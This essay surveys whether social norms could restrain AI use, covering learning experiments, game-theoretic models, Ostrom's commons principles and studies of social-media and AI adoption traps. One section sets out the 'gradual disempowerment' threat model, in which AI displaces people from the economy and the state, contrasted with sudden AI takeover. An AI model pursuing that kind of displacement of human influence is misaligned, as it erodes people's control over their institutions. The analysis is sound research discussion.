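# Can societies limit their reliance on AI through social norms rather than rules?

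## What restraint would have to prevent

Restraint in the use of AI means using AI systems less often than one could, or keeping them away from certain tasks. A student may write an essay without a chatbot, and a company may leave hiring decisions to its staff. Some people hold back out of taste or distrust, but restraint usually spreads through a whole society by social norms, rules, or both.

A social norm is a pattern of behaviour that people follow because they believe others follow it and expect them to. People enforce it through approval and disapproval. A rule is a formal requirement that a state, school, employer or other authority sets and enforces. Breaking either can bring a sanction, meaning any penalty that others impose, from a cold look to a fine or expulsion. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, explains that institutional economists make a similar distinction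 between formal institutions, such as laws and contracts, and informal ones, such as customs.

In practice, norms and rules are hard to separate. Suppose a family, a school and a state each want a fifteen-year-old to do homework without a chatbot. The parents announce that nobody at home uses one for schoolwork. This is a rule because they could confiscate a phone, but they seldom check, and the child obeys mostly because an older sister does and the parents would be disappointed otherwise. The school bans chatbots in its code of conduct and gives a mark of zero as the penalty. Teachers do not watch pupils do their homework, so the ban works in classes where pupils look down on copying and fails where they think everybody copies. The state passes a law that requires chatbot companies to turn minors away. This is clearly a rule, yet parents who dislike it can log their children in, and parents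 who like it may start telling one another that decent families don't allow chatbots. A rough test of whether people are following a norm or a rule is how much they would still obey if the authority stopped punishing them.

The state's law also differs from the other two because it binds the seller. The family and the school rely on demand-side restraint, in which people use less of a product while its makers carry on as before. Whether that is enough depends on which of two harms we consider.

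### Overreliance

Overreliance means depending on AI in ways that lower the quality of the result or erode the user's own skill or judgement. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on the dangers of AI, uses "enfeeblement" for a society-wide version, in which people come to depend on AI for mental work they used to do themselves. Even then, the person who stops practising is the first to lose the skill.

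Researchers measure whether AI harms learning by giving some learners access to it, taking the access away, and then testing everyone unaided. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiment of this kind, which involved nearly a thousand high school mathematics students in Turkey. Some practised with "GPT Base", which behaved like ordinary ChatGPT, and others with "GPT Tutor", which used the same model, GPT-4, but gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions. During practice, GPT Base raised grades by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%. When tested without the tools, students who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than students who had never had access. This compares two groups, so it does not mean that anyone lost 17% of what they already knew. The harm largely disappeared with GPT Tutor. *Without Guardrails, Generative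 AI Can Harm Education*, from Knowledge at Wharton, reports that students who had used AI, including high achievers, were also too optimistic about their own learning. People who do not notice that AI has harmed their learning have little reason to limit their use of it.

A few minutes of help may be enough to produce a similar effect in adults. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomised trials with 1,222 Americans recruited online. In the first trial, one group worked through twelve fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The model had been given every solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the result. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone faced three more problems alone. The AI group solved 57% of them, compared with 74% for the control group, and skipped 20%,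 compared with 11%. Because wrong answers carried no penalty, Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up.

That first gap is probably too wide. The first trial excluded participants who failed to solve at least three of the practice problems, but weak participants with AI could pass this filter by copying. The second trial screened participants with a pretest instead, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%, with no significant difference in skipping. In the third trial, on reading comprehension, the gap was 76% against 89%, and the AI group again skipped more. Performance therefore fell in all three trials, but persistence fell in only two, one of which had the faulty filter. The tests also came right after sessions of ten to fifteen minutes, so it is unknown whether the effect lasts even until the next day.

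Other experiments point the opposite way. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it, with or without AI. On an immediate unaided test, the students with AI access scored 0.28 standard deviations higher (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average). A week later they were still 0.21 ahead, though chance could explain this (p = 0.068). Cheating may account for part of the immediate gain, because students in the AI group broke the test's rules more often, and leaving out those who admitted it cuts the effect to 0.15. Still, the result is not unusual, as Contractor and Reyes calculate an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations across fourteen other studies.

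Two more randomised studies had results in between. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) describes a university course on mathematical proof in which students with early access to AI support scored about two and a half points higher on homework, but no better on the midterm they then sat without it. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports that adults with less education kept a modest part of their gain after the assistant was removed, more educated adults showed no significant change, and neither group did worse for having used it.

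What people ask the AI to do seems to explain much of the disagreement. Contractor and Reyes read their students' chat logs and found that 61% of users worked with the AI, mainly by asking it to explain things, while 9% had it do the work for them. With the AI, that 9% wrote essays 1.5 standard deviations better than the control group's, but they had lost the whole advantage a week later, when they wrote unaided. This was only a handful of people, but Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern in their second trial. Participants who mostly took answers from the AI later solved 65% of the test problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about as many as the control group. People in both studies chose how to use the AI, so differences in character or motivation could explain the results. The Turkish experiment is stronger on this point because the researchers decided who got the hint-giving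 version.

How long students spend on their work also matters. Contractor and Reyes gave both groups the same session, and both spent about equally long on it, so we can learn little from their result about students who use AI to finish early. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a working paper in which Strömberg and colleagues followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students over thirty months. They estimated that homework scores rose but closed-book exam scores fell after students took up AI. Contractor and Reyes add that the loss fell mainly on students who raced through their homework, while AI users who took as long as everyone else scored the same as non-users. The Chinese study was not a randomised experiment, but it covers real schooling over years, which none of the trials does.

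The case for having people do their own thinking is therefore much stronger than the case for avoiding AI altogether. But a social norm for this would be hard to enforce, because people have to notice behavior to disapprove of it. Classmates can see that a student has a chatbot open, but they can't easily tell whether she is asking it for an explanation or for the answer.

More encouragingly, people who abstain from AI may overrate what they are giving up. Contractor and Reyes asked their students to guess how much AI access had changed, or would have changed, their scores on the test a week later. Students who had gone without it guessed 25.5 percentage points, and those who had had access guessed 3.0. The measured effect was 3.9. If this holds beyond one group of undergraduates, correcting the mistake might make abstaining easier.

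Liu and colleagues expect little from restraint by users. They call reduced use time and similar measures "band-aids" because the temptation to hand work over is always there, and they would rather developers build systems that sometimes decline to help. They tested neither remedy. The GPT Tutor results lend some support to redesign, but a student who wants the answer can open a different chatbot.

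### Gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation step by step. A student who does her own homework keeps her skills whatever her classmates do, but a person cannot avoid gradual disempowerment just by abstaining from AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues developed the concept in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) as an alternative to the more familiar scenario in which AI systems seize power suddenly. In their version, humans can lose influence without any AI plotting to take it.

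Their argument begins with why large institutions serve people as well as they do. Part of the reason is that people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues give more weight to a less obvious reason, which is that institutions need people. Labour receives about 60% of US gross domestic product and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so the economy depends on what people can do and what they want. States need taxpayers, and they need soldiers and officials, who can refuse an order. Customs and beliefs also need living people to pass them on, and a custom that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them.

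AI that does this work better or more cheaply removes the need for people to do it. A firm that insists on close human oversight loses ground to one that lets AI decide, and governments face similar pressure from rival governments. Over time, firms and governments that resist this pressure are displaced by those that don't. Strikes and boycotts, which people use deliberately to exert control, also weaken. Strikers have no leverage over an employer who can do without them, and boycotters have less money to withhold as their incomes shrink. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which rely more on oil revenue than on taxes, as an existing example of governments that can neglect their citizens.

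Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy state may fail to rein in a runaway economy, and a healthy culture may fail to rein in both, because whichever of the three has more power can reshape the others. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the profit on lobbying and persuasion, as tobacco companies did for decades. Fixing the problem in one place can also move it to another. If the state supports everyone out of taxes on AI, for example, citizens rely on a state that no longer needs them. If this process runs to its end, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes in any way that matters, perhaps not even enough to keep themselves alive.

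This sequence is inferred from incentives, and nobody has observed all of it. The argument also depends heavily on AI becoming a better substitute for people across nearly all mental work, which earlier machines never were. Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators, such as the share of output that comes from AI and the share of major company decisions that AI makes, but they admit that the degree of human influence is hard to measure.

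Kulveit and colleagues treat social norms both as something AI could weaken and as a way to keep AI from gaining too much influence. They list cultural norms that support human agency and oppose AI that is too autonomous or not accountable enough, along with legal requirements for human oversight and taxes on AI revenue. They expect all of these measures to be mostly stopgaps, though perhaps useful ones on the way to a more lasting solution. Each measure gives up some of the value AI could produce, and the more it gives up, the stronger the incentive to get around it. Each also works poorly unless nearly everyone joins, because countries that limit their use of AI may end up weaker than those that don't. These problems apply to both norms and rules, so they aren't a reason to prefer rules.

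Norms face some additional problems. Societies took decades to grow wary of spam, online radicalisation and addictive social media, and AI may bring new hazards faster than people can form norms about them. As more conversation and entertainment pass through AI, people who avoid it miss out on more company. Some people also already have an interest in weakening norms, and Kulveit and colleagues mention those who want to remove the stigma from romantic relationships with AI.

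Overreliance could feed this process. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a paper on how people use language models in real life, distinguishes "situational disempowerment", in which relying on AI distorts a person's picture of reality or leads to value judgements that are not truly their own, from the more permanent and structural kind that Kulveit and colleagues describe. It suggests that the first could contribute to the second. If people working with AI produce results that drift from human values, and still outcompete people working alone, then important work as a whole drifts too. Liu and colleagues go further and present their experiments as cognitive evidence for gradual disempowerment, which is a large inference to draw from three fraction problems. A population could also lose its influence without any cognitive decline if employers and governments no longer needed it.

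Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that Kulveit and colleagues assume technology sets the course and society follows "without meaningful opposition". He argues that their feedback loops all make matters worse and none slows the process. Yet people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood's writers went on strike partly over AI in 2023. Jedlička adds that the professionals AI now threatens may be better placed to organise than the weavers were. He also expects the United States, the European Union and China to adopt AI at different speeds and under different institutions, whereas Kulveit and colleagues foresee global and permanent disempowerment. His own term, "social singularity", describes a point at which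 the mere expectation of very advanced AI provokes a reaction strong enough to redirect its development.

The criticism is fair but limited. A norm of restraint is the kind of braking force that Jedlička finds missing, and he gives good reasons to think that people will try to apply one. His historical evidence is less helpful for judging whether they will succeed. He concedes that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupts it. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they think economic pressure will wear it down and that states with AI-run surveillance and policing could stop protest early. The two sides disagree about how strong the opposing forces are, and neither has measured them.

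### Three tests for any form of restraint

To prevent either harm, a form of restraint has to pass certain tests, and the two harms do not make equal demands.

The usual measure of whether enough people take up restraint is adherence, the share of people who follow a norm, pledge or rule. Reducing overreliance requires no minimum adherence, because a pupil who starts doing her own work benefits even if only one in ten does so. But a small minority achieves almost nothing against gradual disempowerment, because others fill the places its members leave.

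Restraint would have to last, because skill takes years to build and a month without chatbots protects little of it. People are also likely to give up more by abstaining as AI improves. A norm that they keep while chatbots are only somewhat better than they are may not survive once chatbots are much better, and a short trial cannot show whether it would.

Social norms would have to restrain the firms and states that drive the replacement of people with AI. Families could keep chatbots out of every home in a country while its companies went on automating office work and its ministries went on automating decisions. That may not matter much if the concern is overreliance at home or at school. But it is close to the whole problem for Kulveit and colleagues, who argue that employers and governments stay responsive to people because they need them.

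## Theory: when a norm of restraint can hold

Whether a norm could spread widely, last for years and reach firms depends on why people follow norms. In *The Grammar of Society*, a philosophical study of norms, Bicchieri argues that people prefer to follow a norm only as long as they believe that enough others follow it and expect them to do the same. For some people, those expectations matter only if they come with a risk of punishment.

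Norms differ from habits and tastes because following a norm depends on what other people do and think. In Bicchieri's example, people brush their teeth whether or not they expect others to. Likewise, a novelist who enjoys writing every sentence herself will avoid AI whatever other novelists do. A student who avoids it because his classmates do, and because they would think less of him otherwise, is following a norm. The difference becomes visible only when the people around them start using chatbots, because the novelist will still avoid AI but the student will start using it too.

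Beliefs about other people can also be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes a survey in which every landlord was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but guessed that only half of other landlords would be. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Similarly, most students in a class might prefer to work without AI while each assumes that the rest use it and see nothing wrong with it. Telling them what their classmates prefer could start a norm of restraint without changing anyone's preferences. Accurate information could also end such a norm, since people who think that hardly anybody uses AI may abstain for years, then quickly stop abstaining once they learn how many others secretly use it.

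### Coordination and the prisoner's dilemma

How much enforcement a norm needs depends on what people gain by breaking it while others comply. Suppose each member of a study group would rather work through problems together than with a chatbot, but only if the others turn up. Game theorists call this a coordination game. A student would rather join the others if they come, so nobody has to pressure her, but she has no reason to go if they all stay at home. Either pattern sustains itself, and switching between them is hard.

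Now suppose two students compete for marks. Both are better off if neither uses AI than if both do, but if only one uses it, that student gets ahead. The table gives one student's payoffs in invented units.

| One student's choice | The other abstains | The other uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 3 | 1 |
| Use AI, with no norm | 4 | 2 |
| Use AI, with disapproval that costs 2 | 2 | 2 |

Without a norm, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each student does better by using AI whatever the other does, so both use it and get 2, although both would get 3 if they abstained. The bottom row adds disapproval from a student who abstains (a fellow user doesn't object). A student who uses AI when the other abstains now gets 2, so abstaining is better. If the other student uses AI, using it is still better. The norm turns the dilemma into a coordination game with two stable outcomes, one in which both students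 abstain and one in which both use AI.

Bicchieri thinks norms of cooperation generally work this way, and she stresses that the change lasts only while each person expects enough others to comply. Otherwise people go back to playing the original game. The disapproval must also outweigh what a student gains by being the only one to use AI, which is 1 in this example. Mild disapproval might be enough for a weekly exercise, but probably not for an exam that decides who gets into medical school.

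A column in the Taipei Times (2005) recalls that ice hockey players left to themselves skated without helmets, yet almost always favoured a helmet rule when they voted in secret. Schelling, in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, quotes a magazine report on why they went without, which lists vanity, fear of ridicule and the belief that a helmet would put them at a disadvantage among the reasons. According to the report, helmets would spread only through fear of injury or a mandatory rule. Players' private wishes were not enough to create a norm, partly because social pressure discouraged helmets. Someone who uses AI every day and votes to restrict it is not necessarily a hypocrite, and may be in the same position as the players.

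The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people often follow norms even when nobody could catch them breaking them. Bicchieri's explanation is that people learn to cooperate in small groups that watch their members, then keep doing so by default elsewhere until it clearly disadvantages them too much. A norm about private AI use therefore has some chance of surviving without surveillance.

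### Thresholds and tipping points

Real groups have more than two people, and their members have different thresholds. A person's threshold is the share of others who must abstain before she will too. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, showed that a group's behavior depends heavily on how these thresholds are distributed. His main example was a riot, but the reasoning also applies to 100 students deciding whether to give up chatbots.

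Suppose that in a group of 100 students, one will abstain from using chatbots whatever the others do, another will abstain once one person has, another once two have, and so on up to a student who waits for 99. Each decision brings in the next student, and eventually all 100 abstain. But if the student who was waiting for one person waits for two instead, only the first student abstains and the other 99 keep using chatbots. An observer would probably conclude that one group cared about doing its own work and the other didn't, although the only difference is that one student waits for one more person.

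A different mix of thresholds produces a tipping point, the share of abstainers above which abstention spreads by itself and below which it shrinks. Say that 10 of the 100 students always abstain, 60 abstain if at least 40 people do, and 30 never will, so the tipping point is 40. If a campaign raises the number of abstainers to 35 for a week, that is too few for the 60, and the number falls back to 10. If the campaign raises it to 45, all 60 abstain and the number rises to 70.

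Suppose a better chatbot comes out, and the 60 students will now abstain only if at least 50 others do, instead of 40. A campaign that reaches 45 students would now fail, but a group that already has 70 abstainers would keep them. An established norm can therefore survive improvements in AI that would stop a new one from forming. If a norm is worth having, this is a reason to start early. Researchers can measure these thresholds, and have done so among Australian teenagers.

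The outcome depends on how widely thresholds vary as well as on their average. Granovetter also considered 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve around an average of 25. When the thresholds lie close together, only about six people end up taking part. Once their standard deviation passes roughly 12.2, the number jumps to nearly 100, because enough people now have thresholds low enough to join early. Friendships also affect who joins. Suppose a student with a threshold of 50% sees that 48 of 100 people abstain. If she weighs everyone equally, she won't join them. But if 20 of the 100 are her friends, 15 of those friends abstain, and she gives friends double weight, the weighted share is 52.5% and she joins.

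This fragility comes partly from assuming that people follow their thresholds exactly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) simulated the bell-curve case again but let people occasionally act a little too early or too late. With exact thresholds, about a quarter of the simulated groups of 100 joined almost completely and the rest stalled. With a little randomness, participation reached 100% within 25 rounds, because somebody always happened to join early and bring the count up to the next person's threshold. Groups of ten stayed unpredictable. One over-cautious student is therefore unlikely to stop a norm from spreading in a large school, though she could in a seminar.

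In all these simulations, everyone can see what everyone else is doing. Students who work at home have to guess, so a norm can stall even when many of them abstain, because the others can't see it.

### A game in which AI gets worse as more people use it

In the examples so far, the harm from AI was assumed. Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, derive it from model collapse, the loss of accuracy and variety that can occur when developers train AI on the output of earlier AI. If this happens, each person who hands work to AI makes the tool slightly worse for everyone.

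In their "collaboration game", members of a large population meet in random pairs to make something together, such as a class assignment or a report. Each person can do their share by hand, give it to AI or do nothing, and over time people copy whoever is doing better. Human work has a value *b*, and the effort lowers the worker's payoff by *c<sub>h</sub>*. Using AI lowers it by a smaller amount, *c<sub>a</sub>*, and produces work with a value of *b* − *mx*, where *x* is the share of people using AI and *m* is the strength of the collapse. Each person's work adds half its value to their own payoff and half to their partner's.

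Suppose *b* = 4.5, working by hand takes 2 units of effort, using AI takes 1.5, and the collapse strength is 2. Two people who both work by hand get 2.25 + 2.25 − 2 = 2.5 each. Neither idles, because that would save 2 units of effort but lose 2.25 in benefit. The first person to use AI produces equally good work with 0.5 less effort and gets 3. Others then copy her, and the quality of AI work falls.

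| Share using AI | Value of AI work | Payoff from human work | Payoff from using AI | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.5 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 2.50 |
| 12.5% | 4.25 | 2.48 | 2.86 | 2.53 |
| 25% | 4.0 | 2.44 | 2.69 | 2.50 |
| 50% | 3.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 100% | 2.5 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

AI use stops spreading at 50%, where the drop in quality cancels out the saving in effort. Everyone then gets 2.25 instead of 2.5. This includes people who never used AI, because they put in the same effort as before but half their partners now contribute something worse. Baumann and colleagues prove more generally that whenever people would do a task without AI, and AI's declining quality leads to a stable mixture of human and AI work, the average payoff is lower than if AI had never arrived.

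In the bottom row, where everyone uses AI, a person who goes back to working by hand gains 0.5, so this is not quite a prisoner's dilemma. Some restraint appears without any norm, but too little.

Baumann and colleagues do not include social disapproval, but it is easy to add. Suppose each use of AI lowers the user's payoff by 0.5 through lost approval. For the first user, this exactly cancels the benefit of saved effort. Further use lowers the quality of AI work, so later users would be worse off using it. A population that starts with human work therefore stays with it and keeps its payoff of 2.5. A penalty of 0.25 would be half as effective, leaving a quarter of people using AI.

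A norm is a fairly inefficient way to limit AI use here. The average payoff is highest, at 2.53, when one person in eight uses AI, and a penalty of 0.375 would produce that share. But disapproval hurts the user and benefits nobody, and subtracting that harm lowers the average to 2.48, less than under complete abstention. A tax of the same size would preserve the gain if the revenue were returned to everyone. But someone has to collect a tax, and putting a price on an act can weaken people's moral reasons for avoiding it, an effect known as crowding out.

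The penalty also has to grow as the technology improves. If undegraded AI work were worth 5.5 instead of 4.5, the first user would gain 1 rather than 0.5, and disapproval would have to hurt twice as much to stop her.

### If AI does not get worse

These results depend heavily on the strength of the collapse. If the strength is 0.4 instead of 2, everyone ends up using AI and the average payoff rises to 2.6, so a norm of restraint would make people worse off. Between 0.5 and 1, everyone still uses AI but is worse off than before. At a strength of 1, the average payoff is 2.0, which is lower than at a strength of 2, because moderate degradation isn't bad enough to drive anyone back to human work.

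Baumann and colleagues cite experiments in which models lose diversity and accuracy when retrained on AI output, and they note that such output is already common in Wikipedia, newspapers and scientific papers. This makes the mechanism plausible, but it doesn't show that the models people use have deteriorated. Those models have improved a great deal while their use has spread, and developers can choose what they train on. The game is best read as an account of what would follow if degradation became severe, and it is weak evidence that restraint is needed now.

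The collapse assumption is the source of the harm in the game, but it also keeps everyone from switching to AI. Without it, AI keeps its advantage of 0.5 however many people use it, everyone switches, and the average payoff rises to 3. Any case for restraint must then rest on costs that the game leaves out, such as lost skills or gradual disempowerment. Unlike falling quality, those costs do not make AI less attractive to the next user, so a norm alone would have to hold people back.

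The norm would also have a tipping point. Suppose the effort saved by using AI is worth 0.5 and only abstainers disapprove, so that the penalty for using AI is 1 when everyone else abstains, 0.5 when half do, and 0 when nobody does. The norm holds as long as more than half the population abstains. Below that, the penalty is smaller than the saving, so more people use AI, which weakens disapproval further until nobody abstains. By then, no disapproval would remain to restore the norm, even if everyone wanted it back.

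*How do social media platforms trap users in networks*, by Donaldson, describes a similar trap in a model by the economists Robert Akerlof, Richard Holden and DJ Thornton. A few "instigators" who gain status from a platform join early, and "resistors" who dislike it follow because they would lose too much socially by staying away. Once the network is established, even a tax equal to the harm each user causes may not dislodge it, and a ban or a tax high enough to destroy the network may be necessary. If AI use works this way, mild disapproval could prevent a harmful pattern but not reverse it.

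### Which tasks a norm should cover

Baumann and colleagues distinguish tasks that people would do anyway from tasks they would otherwise skip, and they do not conclude that people should avoid AI for all of them. In their game, AI always helps with the tasks people would skip, because mediocre work is better than none; their example is automated transcription. The losses arise in tasks like poetry, fiction, journalism and scientific research, where people have good reason to do the work themselves and the results feed into later AI training.

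Habit may undermine a norm that allows AI for chores but discourages it for writing. Baumann and colleagues model an extreme case in which a person must use the same method for chores and creative work. In their numerical example, 40% of people use AI when they do only creative work. As chores fill more of the day, AI becomes more attractive overall, and once chores take up about 56% of the time, everybody uses AI for everything. The average loss compared with a world without AI grows from 0.12 to 0.75. It turns into a gain once chores take up more than about 62% of the time, because without AI, people forced to choose one method would by then have stopped working altogether. Real people can switch between methods, and the harmful spillover from chores to creative work shrinks as switching gets easier. A norm with exceptions would still need boundaries that people find easy to keep, such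 as a room or a time of day without AI.

### Checking what AI produces

A norm could also govern how people use AI. This would fit the experiments on learning, where the harm seemed to come mainly from letting AI do the work. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) describes a prisoner's dilemma between responsible users, who check AI's output when it matters, and delegators, who accept it without checking and produce more. If everyone checks, everyone can trust what they read. But checking takes time, so a delegator with careful colleagues can produce more than they do and still rely on their work.

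Hila worries about "delegation lock-in", in which careful users fall behind once most people delegate to AI and feel forced to delegate too, even as errors build up and people lose the ability to spot them. This is a rat race, in which each person adopts a technology to keep up with the others although most would prefer that nobody had it. Hila allows for a better outcome in which a stubborn minority keeps checking AI's work, partly because some people value understanding for its own sake.

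Disclosure is an easier problem. Hila treats a small team's decision about whether to reveal its AI use as a coordination game. Each member does best to disclose if everyone else does, but gains little by being the only one. A school project group or a small company can settle this by talking. Hila argues that open discussion creates commitments that people feel bound by, whereas noticing that others use AI tends to lead people to use it too. If so, an explicit conversation would work better than silent example.

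A norm of restraint is hard to maintain because people can lie about using AI. Someone who says "I don't use AI" may be protecting her reputation, and colleagues who take her statement as a sign of disapproval may hide their own use instead of stopping. Public support for the norm would then grow while adherence fell. Hila expects larger groups to need audits, disclosure rules and penalties from institutions. The paper is conceptual and has no data on how often any of this happens, but it identifies concealed use as the behaviour a norm would have most trouble changing.

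### Ostrom's conditions for self-government

Hila's view of large groups goes back to the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in the 1960s that large groups need some form of coercion because each member can enjoy a shared benefit without contributing to it. Elinor Ostrom challenged this in *Governing the Commons* (1990) with cases of farmers, herders and fishers who managed shared water, pastures and fishing grounds for long periods without a central government running them. The arrangements that lasted shared several features, three of which are especially relevant to AI: clear membership, monitoring and graduated sanctions, which start mild and grow with repeated offences.

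Clear membership means that people know who may use the resource and who must obey the limits. A school class or a writers' group can meet this condition, but chatbot users as a whole can't, because they don't belong to a common group and mostly never meet. The boundary also has to include the people who compete with one another. If translators in one city agreed to work without AI, they could lose clients to translators elsewhere who hadn't made the same agreement.

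Monitoring is harder still. In the Swiss village of Törbel, one of Ostrom's cases, a household could send only as many cows to the summer pasture as it could feed over the winter, and cows are easy to count. It is much harder to tell whether a student alone in her bedroom is using AI on her phone. Baumann and colleagues recommend tools that detect AI-generated material and labels that record where content came from, but say both would require policy because they could be expensive. A small group can monitor more cheaply by changing the task. Students can write in the same room or explain their essays aloud, and colleagues can ask one another to defend a report without notes.

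Informal sanctions are easy to increase in steps. They can begin with teasing or gossip and move on to open criticism and eventually exclusion, as Amish communities do with members who persist in breaking their rules. But they only work if people notice violations and are willing to punish them. Criticising a friend for using a chatbot is unpleasant, so people would rather leave it to someone else. The critic may also lose friends if half the group uses AI too.

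Many of the communities Ostrom studied had written limits, paid guards and fines. These were rules, even though the users made them. The communities' success suggests that people can restrain themselves without waiting for a national law, but it does not show that disapproval alone would be enough.

Everyday AI use therefore best meets Ostrom's conditions in small groups whose members work together, where a norm could also do the most to protect people's skills. It meets them least in open markets, where firms can gain by replacing people and customers may never find out.

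## Experiments on social pressure to use or avoid AI

Game theory can explain how a norm holds or collapses, but its examples use invented payoffs. Experimenters have measured some of the real ones. They find that people are worse off if they avoid a technology that others use, but lose respect if others learn that they use AI.

### How to find out what something is worth to people

If a researcher asks a parent what she would pay for a chatbot subscription, she can name any figure, because her answer doesn't affect what she gets. Economists solve this problem with the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, a method from 1964. The parent states the most money she would give up for the subscription, and a computer then draws a random sum. She gets the subscription if her figure is higher than the sum, and the money otherwise.

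Her figure determines whether she gets the subscription or the money, but not how much money is offered, so she does best by telling the truth. Suppose the subscription is worth $25 to her. If she says $10 and the computer draws $15, she gets $15 instead of a subscription she values at $25. If she says $40 and the computer draws $30, she gets the subscription instead of $30. The method also works in reverse for a product that people already use, with participants stating the smallest payment they would accept to give it up.

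### Product market traps

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, used the reverse version with American college students who were on TikTok or Instagram. Each student put a price on four weeks without the app in three situations. In the first, only that student left. In the second, the researchers also offered the other participating students at the university money to leave. In the third, all participating students lost the app together, and a student could ask to be paid for this or offer to pay for it. The averages below come from the group's later summary, *Product market traps in social media* (2026).

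| Four weeks without the app | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | wants $55 | wants $47 |
| Leaving when others are also asked to leave | wants $39 | wants $37 |
| Switching it off for everyone taking part | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |
| The same, counting the answers of non-users too | would pay $43 | would pay $9 |

Bursztyn and colleagues found that students wanted an average of $55 to quit TikTok on their own, but would have paid an average of $24 to lose it if the other students lost it too. They call this a product market trap, a market in which many active users of a product would prefer that it did not exist.

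They define the trap with two conditions. Let *u*(1, *X*) be what a person gets from using a product when a share *X* of other people use it, *u*(0, *X*) what she gets from not using it, and *p* the price. A world without the product counts as zero. She is trapped if

*u*(1, *X*) − *p* > *u*(0, *X*)  and  *u*(1, *X*) − *p* < 0.

She is better off using the product than abstaining, but she would be better off still if nobody had it. Both conditions can hold only if *u*(0, *X*) is negative, meaning that other people's use makes life worse for someone who abstains. On average, TikTok users were $24 worse off than on a campus without the app, and quitting alone would have made them another $55 worse off, which suggests that a lone abstainer loses $79.

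By this measure, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid for a switch-off. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked users who preferred a world without the app why they kept using it, the most common reason was fear of missing out, which 40% gave for TikTok and 76% for Instagram. The researchers also ran the experiment with map apps, to check whether students just disliked technology companies or liked the idea of everyone putting down their phones. Students wanted to keep their map apps, and only 5% said they would prefer a world without them.

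The second row of the table, the most useful for thinking about norms, shows that the average user would still want $39 to leave TikTok if most other students left. For the average user, this is a prisoner's dilemma. But according to Bursztyn and colleagues' detailed results, about 8% of TikTok users would have left alone without payment, and 28% would have done so when the researchers asked others to leave as well. For Instagram, the share rose from 14% to 31%. Seeing others leave might be enough for those students, while the remaining 70% or so would need a further push, such as disapproval.

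The size of the trap is uncertain. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users who started the survey agreed to take part, and people who love an app probably refused more often. Among the Instagram users who refused, 39% said they would prefer a world without it, compared with 57% of those who agreed. The campus-wide switch-off was also unlikely to happen, because the researchers had to recruit two thirds of a university's students and the survey company's panel covered about 7% of students at these colleges. Participants didn't seem to know this, since they put the chance for Instagram at about 45%. When asked directly, only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer to live in a world without it, compared with the 60% who would have paid for the switch-off.

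### Parents and the AI rat race

In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) tested whether parents buy AI for their children out of fear that they will fall behind in class without it. The two main experiments, published in a scientific journal in 2026 as *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions*, involved 1,992 parents of 13- to 18-year-olds in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Each parent put a price on a three-month premium subscription to the chatbot Claude, worth $60, for their teenager. They did this four times, supposing that 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI.

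In the first experiment, with 993 American parents, average willingness to pay rose by $1.83 for every ten percentage points of peer use. It went from roughly $17 at 20% peer use to $28 at 80%, an increase of more than 60%.

All of these parents had read that AI helps with writing and language tasks while students are using it. About half had also read a warning about the lower unaided test scores that Bastani and colleagues found in Turkey. Parents who read the warning expected AI to harm thinking skills, while the others expected it to help. The warning also raised from 44% to 57% the share who would prefer that no student be allowed to use AI. But it lowered willingness to pay by only 36 cents, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

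Of the 993 parents, 458 wanted no student to use AI although their own teenager did. When the researchers asked why, a fifth of these parents mentioned the pressure to keep up, which was the most common reason. Others said they allowed AI only for limited purposes, or that they could not control what their child did.

An invented example shows how a rat race can lead a sensible parent to buy AI for her child while wishing it did not exist. Suppose that once the other children in a class use AI, a child who doesn't is $40 worse off than if nobody had it. Using AI would gain her $60, but her mother expects $30 of lasting harm to her skills and has to pay $20 for the subscription. The child ends up $30 worse off with AI (−40 + 60 − 30 − 20) and $40 worse off without it, so her mother buys the subscription. If a warning then raises the expected harm to $35, the child ends up $35 worse off with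 AI, so her mother still buys it but has more reason to want a ban.

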